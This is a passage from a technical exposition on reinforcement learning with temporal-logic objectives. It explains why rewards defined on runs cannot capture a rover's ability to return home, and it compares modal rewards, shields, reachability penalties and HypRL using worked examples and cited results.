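1. Translate the formula into an automaton that reads the trace.
2. Combine the automaton with the MDP into a product.
3. Pay a reward when the automaton enters certain states.
4. Train a policy to maximise the expected total, usually with less weight on later rewards.

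*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) describes the first two steps as the standard approach. The automaton is usually a *Büchi automaton*, which accepts a trace if it can visit an accepting state infinitely often while reading the trace. For GF home, two states are enough. The automaton is in At Home, the accepting state, if the latest entry of the trace contains "home", and in Away otherwise.

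For some formulas, a Büchi automaton has to guess. For FG home, it has to guess when the rover comes home for good. A *limit-deterministic* automaton makes such guesses only in its first part. In training, the guess becomes an extra action the agent can choose. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) cites the theorem that software can convert every LTL formula into an automaton of this kind that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula.

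The translation into an automaton is exact, but the last two steps can change the objective. The designer wants a high probability of satisfying the formula, while the training algorithm usually maximises the *expected discounted return*, which multiplies a reward received after t steps by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) treats satisfaction probability and discounted return as separate objectives.

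Maximizing discounted return can conflict with satisfying GF home. Suppose that the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the rover receives a reward of 1 for each step at home. One policy keeps the rover at home for ten steps and then drives it into a ditch, where it stays forever. Its discounted return is 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹, or about 6.5. Another policy brings the rover home at every tenth step forever, for a return of 1 + 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9²⁰ + …, or about 1.5. Only the second policy satisfies GF home, but training would favor the first because its return is higher. A discount factor close enough to 1 reverses the order of these two policies, but how close depends on the environment.

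*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reviews earlier work on problems of this kind. A 2014 method used a simple discounted reward, but a 2019 paper proved that the method did not guarantee an optimal policy. In 2024, another group showed that reward machines can translate LTL objectives into an undiscounted long-run average reward.

Rewards from LTL formulas also tend to be rare. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, add smaller rewards for progress through the automaton. They give each product state s a number Φ(s), which is positive if the automaton has made new progress there, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′. This does not change which policies are optimal. In one test, an agent on a slippery 10 × 10 grid had to visit three goals in order. After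 75 training episodes, it succeeded 99.8% of the time with the extra rewards and 5.7% without them. Training without them took 175 episodes to converge.

Their planner also abandons a simulated run once the automaton can no longer accept it. If the formula forbids the rover from touching a hazard, for instance, one touch makes the formula permanently false. This check finds traps in the automaton, but it misses a ditch, which is a trap in the environment. The automaton for GF home can always move from Away to At Home if the next entry contains "home". Once the rover is in a ditch, no such entry will ever come, but the planner can't detect this from the automaton.

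### Two MDPs that rewards on runs cannot separate

The proof uses two MDPs with the states Dock and Field. In both, the rover starts at Dock, where it can "stay" or "drive out" to Field. In Field it can "work", which keeps it there, or try to "return", which leads to Dock in the *open* MDP but leaves the rover in Field in the *blocked* MDP. Without the actions, these are the systems R1 and R3.

Consider two policies. The policy Work drives to Field and works there forever, and the policy Stay remains at Dock. Neither ever uses "return", the only action whose effect differs. Work therefore produces the same run in both MDPs, namely

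Dock, drive out, Field, work, Field, work, …

and so does Stay. Any reward that depends only on the run gives Work the same value in both MDPs, and likewise for Stay. This covers Markovian rewards, reward machines, rewards derived from LTL, and rewards that depend on the entire history. It makes no difference whether training adds, discounts or averages them.

Suppose the designer wants to give the rover a reward of 1 for entering Field and a penalty of 10 when it first enters a state from which it cannot return.

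| Policy | Value in the open MDP | Value in the blocked MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 − 10 = −9 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

The designer prefers Work in the open MDP and Stay in the blocked one. Any reward on runs must rank the two policies the same way in both MDPs, so no such reward can match the designer's ranking in both.

The proof still works, with a slightly different task, if the designer cares only about the best policy and not about how the others rank. Suppose that the rover earns 1 for each step of work, that γ is 0.9, and that the charge of 10 stays the same. Work is then worth 0.9 + 0.9² + …, or 9, in the open MDP, where it is the only best policy. In the blocked MDP it is worth 9 − 10 = −1, so Stay is the only best policy there. No reward on runs can produce both optima, because it would have to value Work above Stay in one MDP and below it in the other, and it gives each policy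 the same value in both.

Rewarding trips home separates the MDPs, because some policies take the action "return". For example, the rover could earn 5 whenever it drives from Field to Dock and lose 1 whenever it enters Field. In the blocked MDP it would stay at Dock, which is what the designer wants, but in the open MDP it would drive back and forth forever instead of working. This is the same mistake as replacing AG EF home with GF home.

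### Modal tasks

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) introduces a general class of tasks, called *modal* tasks, that depend on what an agent could do. One example is the instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its start state.

An ordinary reward function assigns a number to each state and action. A *modal reward function* can also depend on the transition function, which gives the probability of every outcome of every action. In the Dock and Field example, the modal reward for driving out is 1 if the transition function allows a return from Field and −9 if it does not. All other rewards are 0.

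Their Theorem 3 has two halves:

- In any one environment, some ordinary reward function ranks all policies as the modal one does.
- Unless the modal reward is *vacuous*, no ordinary reward function does so in every environment.

Inserting the known transition function into the modal reward proves the first half. In the blocked MDP, for example, this gives an ordinary reward of −9 for driving out. The second half follows almost directly from the definition of "vacuous". Skalse and Abate call a modal reward vacuous if a single ordinary reward function ranks policies as the modal reward does under every transition function. We therefore cannot tell from the theorem whether a particular task, such as being always able to return, is vacuous. Showing that it isn't requires environments, such as the open and blocked MDPs, in which the task ranks the same policies differently for a reason that no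 ordinary reward can capture.

Skalse and Abate's result is about Markovian rewards, so it leaves open whether adding memory would help. Memory does not make it possible to reward the ability to return, because the example covers every reward defined on runs, including those that depend on history.

They argue that an ordinary reward for each environment is not enough, because writing it would mean listing all the states from which the agent can return, and reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments that the designer does not know in such detail. This objection is strong for a rover on unmapped terrain but weaker for a warehouse robot whose designers have a reliable map and simulator, since a computer can then make the list.

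They also explain why someone might prefer a modal task to a simpler one. An agent that only avoids unsafe states in a simulator may stay very close to them, which is dangerous if the simulator is slightly wrong. An agent that avoids states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one leaves a margin for such errors.

### How this differs from other limits on rewards

There are tasks that no Markovian reward can express, even in a single known environment. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows this for three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies and an ordering of finite runs. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Any direction is acceptable, so a Markovian reward would have to make all four directions equally good in every state, and it would then also reward an agent for switching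 between them.

A reward machine solves this problem by storing the agent's first direction and rewarding only steps in that direction. By contrast, a Markovian reward is enough to reward the ability to return in a single known environment, but no reward machine can do so in every environment, however much memory it has.

Abel and colleagues' Theorem 4.7 is closer to the example with two MDPs. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all. They also give an efficient linear-programming algorithm that finds one reward for a finite list of environments whenever such a reward exists. In their task, the set or ordering stays fixed while the environment changes, whereas in a modal task the desired ordering itself changes, since Work is better than Stay only if the way home is open. For both kinds of task, the designer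 may need to know which environment the agent will face.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective, including Markovian rewards, reward machines and LTL. It counts one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, the first can produce all the policy orderings that the second can. This comparison does not reveal the problem with modal tasks, because the designer may write a new objective for each environment. The first half of Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that even Markovian rewards can express every modal task if the reward may be chosen separately for each environment.

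LTL and reward machines do have different limits. Suppose a rover in R1 always leaves Dock at once, and in Field drives home with probability ε at each step. The rover satisfies GF home with probability 1 if ε is positive, however small, but with probability 0 if ε is 0. The discounted return from a reward machine cannot jump like this, because a tiny change in the policy changes it only slightly. But LTL gives each run a value of 0 or 1, so it cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment.

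None of the 17 formalisms can express the designer's task with the same objective in both MDPs. Each evaluates a policy by the runs it produces, the probabilities of those runs, or the policy itself. For each of the policies Work and Stay, all of these are the same in the open and blocked MDPs. Replacing a single reward with several, or adding a penalty for risk, does not help, because the objective needs information about actions the agent does not take.

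### Rewards that use a transition model

If the designer has a transition model, a program can compute the label can_return and supply it to a reward machine. The machine subtracts 10 from the reward the first time it reads a set of labels without can_return, and its state then records that it has done so. Field has the label in the open MDP but not in the blocked one, so the policy Work now produces different traces in the two MDPs and the proof no longer applies.

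The penalty must still outweigh the reward from working in Field. With γ = 0.9, a lifetime of that work is worth 9, so a penalty of 10 keeps the rover out of the trap. With γ = 0.99, it is worth 99, so the rover would enter the trap despite the penalty and earn 89 overall. A designer who treats the ability to return as a safety requirement should therefore make the penalty larger than any total the rover could earn, or forbid the step.

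If the model contains a way out of a ditch that doesn't exist in reality, the ditch gets the label can_return and training doesn't teach the rover to avoid it. Omitting a real way out only makes the rover avoid a place it could safely visit.

Using a probability instead of a yes-or-no label does not necessarily make the rover cautious. Suppose the designer thinks Field has a 50% chance of being a trap and multiplies the penalty by this probability. With γ = 0.9, entering Field is then worth 9 − 5 = 4, so the rover enters. This may be sensible for an ordinary penalty, but it does not guarantee that the rover can return.

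### Learning which states have a way back

An agent can also learn where return is possible. Skalse and Abate outline a method that trains two value estimates together, one for the main task and one for returning to the start state. The second, V(s), estimates how much reward the agent could collect from state s if it received 1 each time it entered the start state and nothing otherwise. They suggest multiplying the main reward by tanh(V(s′)), where s′ is the next state. Because tanh is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 for large values, the agent receives no reward for moving to a state from which it cannot return.

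The agent does not have to practise returning all the time, because some algorithms, such as Q-learning, can estimate the value of one policy from steps the agent took under another. The rover can therefore improve its estimate of how well it could get home while it works in the field. The reward now depends on experience from earlier runs, so it is no longer a function of the current run alone.

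Skalse and Abate present this as a sketch and leave its implementation and testing to future work. Their formula has at least two weaknesses when applied to the rover:

- *Distance resembles a trap.* Suppose that γ for the return estimate is 0.99 and that staying at Dock counts as entering it. The multiplier is almost exactly 1 when the rover is one step from Dock. It falls to 0.58 at 500 steps and to 0.004 at 1,000 steps, even if the way home is certain. A γ closer to 1 helps, but only up to some greater distance.
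- *A trap can become attractive.* If each step of the main task costs 1, multiplying by 0 removes the cost. The rover then does better by driving into a ditch. The main reward must not be negative.

The estimates should eventually become correct if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, but a real rover cannot do this after entering a trap. Until the estimates are accurate, the method gives no guarantee. One overestimate is enough to make a ditch look safe, and an agent that searches for high rewards is likely to find the places where its estimates are too high. Safe exploration methods avoid some of this danger by requiring evidence of a way back before the agent enters a new state.

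The same two-part design works with other estimates. Skalse and Abate mention learning whether PCTL formulas hold and making the reward depend on the answers. For example, P>0(F home) would distinguish a long way home from a trap, but the agent would still have to learn whether the formula holds.

### Shields

A *shield* checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that are unsafe. It keeps the agent out of traps even when the reward for entering one would outweigh a penalty.

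To protect the ability to return, it is not enough to block steps into states without can_return. The rover beside a gorge has a tiny chance of crossing safely, so its state has the label, yet its only way home will almost certainly destroy it. A stricter shield for a finite MDP works as follows:

1. Delete every state from which the available actions offer no route home.
2. Delete every action that might lead to a deleted state, and every state that has no actions left.
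3. Repeat both steps until nothing changes.
4. During training and use, allow only the remaining actions.

In the example, step 1 deletes the bottom of the gorge, and step 2 deletes the action of crossing. There is now no route home from the field, so the next round deletes the field and the action of driving there. The rover may then only stay at the dock. In general, if the initial state is not deleted, some policy can bring the rover home with probability 1 from every state it can enter.

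A comparison in *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) shows what shields can achieve, although it concerns collisions and not return. Two agents had to reach their goals on four grid maps without colliding. Hsu and colleagues compared ordinary training, the same training with a shield, and their own method, HypRL, which derives a reward from a HyperLTL formula. The table gives average steps and collisions after 1,000 training episodes.

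| Map | Ordinary training | With a shield | With HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 steps, 0.19 collisions | 17.4 steps, 0 collisions | 7.6 steps, 0.25 collisions |
| Pentagon | 36.5 steps, 0.28 collisions | 75.2 steps, 0 collisions | 11.9 steps, 0.53 collisions |
| SUNY | 12.0 steps, 0.01 collisions | 11.5 steps, 0 collisions | 12.5 steps, 0 collisions |
| MIT | 41.3 steps, 0.20 collisions | 33.5 steps, 0 collisions | 23.2 steps, 0 collisions |

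Only the shield prevented collisions on all four maps. HypRL was faster on three of them, but on two it averaged more collisions than ordinary training, though the differences are within the reported errors. For a requirement that must never fail, the shield's extra steps may be acceptable.

The shield's guarantee depends on its model including every possible outcome of each action. The model does not need exact probabilities, because the procedure only considers which outcomes are possible. But if the model omits a 0.1% chance that an action sends the rover into a ditch, a rover that takes this action 1,000 times has only about a 37% chance of avoiding the ditch. Many successful trials do not rule out such an omission, because an accident with a probability of 0.3% fails to appear in 1,000 trials about 5% of the time.

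Hau and Abate tested a weaker safeguard that uses a learned model. Before each action, the agent estimates the chance that the action will lead directly to an unsafe state. If the chance is above a threshold, the agent takes its second-best action instead. Over 40 training episodes, this reduced the average number of violations by about 13%, from 21.5 to 18.7. In the first ten episodes, when the model had little data, the safeguard made no real difference, with 8.2 violations against 8.1. It checks only one step ahead, so it would stop a rover at the edge of a ditch but not at the top of a slope that leads into it. To protect the agent's ability to return, the safeguard would need labels that take later steps into account.

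### Penalties for lost options

Skalse and Abate count research on avoiding side effects among the existing work on modal tasks. They cite, for example, *relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018), which penalises an agent for making states unreachable that would have stayed reachable if it had done nothing.

In a simple version, the penalty for a step is the fraction of all states that become unreachable, multiplied by a weight. In the blocked MDP, a rover at Dock can reach both states, but after driving out it can reach only Field. Half the states have become unreachable, so a weight of 20 gives a penalty of 10. In the open MDP, the rover can still reach both states after driving out, so there is no penalty. The resulting values are −9 in the blocked MDP and 1 in the open MDP, as the designer wanted.

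However, the method protects access to states in general, and home may be only one of many. Suppose the rover is in an environment with 1,000 states and passes through a one-way gate, so that it can still reach every state except its dock. It has lost one state in 1,000, so with a weight of 20 the penalty is only 0.02. Counting only home states solves this problem but ignores other side effects.

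The penalty compares two estimates, so an error in either one can make it fail. Like the other methods, it fails if the agent wrongly believes that it can leave a trap. It also fails if the agent wrongly believes that it can already no longer get home, because the agent then expects no penalty for driving into a real trap.

### Learning from several runs at once

HypRL instead evaluates several runs together. A HyperLTL formula can require that for every run of one agent there is a suitable run of another. HypRL replaces "there is" with a function that produces the second run from the first. It measures how close the pair of finite runs comes to satisfying the formula and trains both policies with this number as the reward.

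In one test, a firefighter had to put out fires while a medic rescued victims, and the medic could not enter a burning area. On a 3 × 3 grid, the medic needed an average of 787 steps with a hand-written reward and 144 with HypRL. On a 5 × 5 grid, the hand-written reward led to a timeout, while HypRL took about 8,058 steps.

If every state has its own label, HyperLTL can express the reset property, so the second run could show how to return to the reset state from a state that the first run visits. Training would then produce a working policy and one that shows how to return. None of Hsu and colleagues' case studies tests a requirement of this form.

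The trained policies would also prove less than the formula states. HypRL samples the runs for "every run" from a policy trained for the same score, so it does not examine every run the environment allows. A rover could therefore score well by never leaving its dock. A successful return would prove that a route exists in the training environment, but a failure would not prove that none exists.
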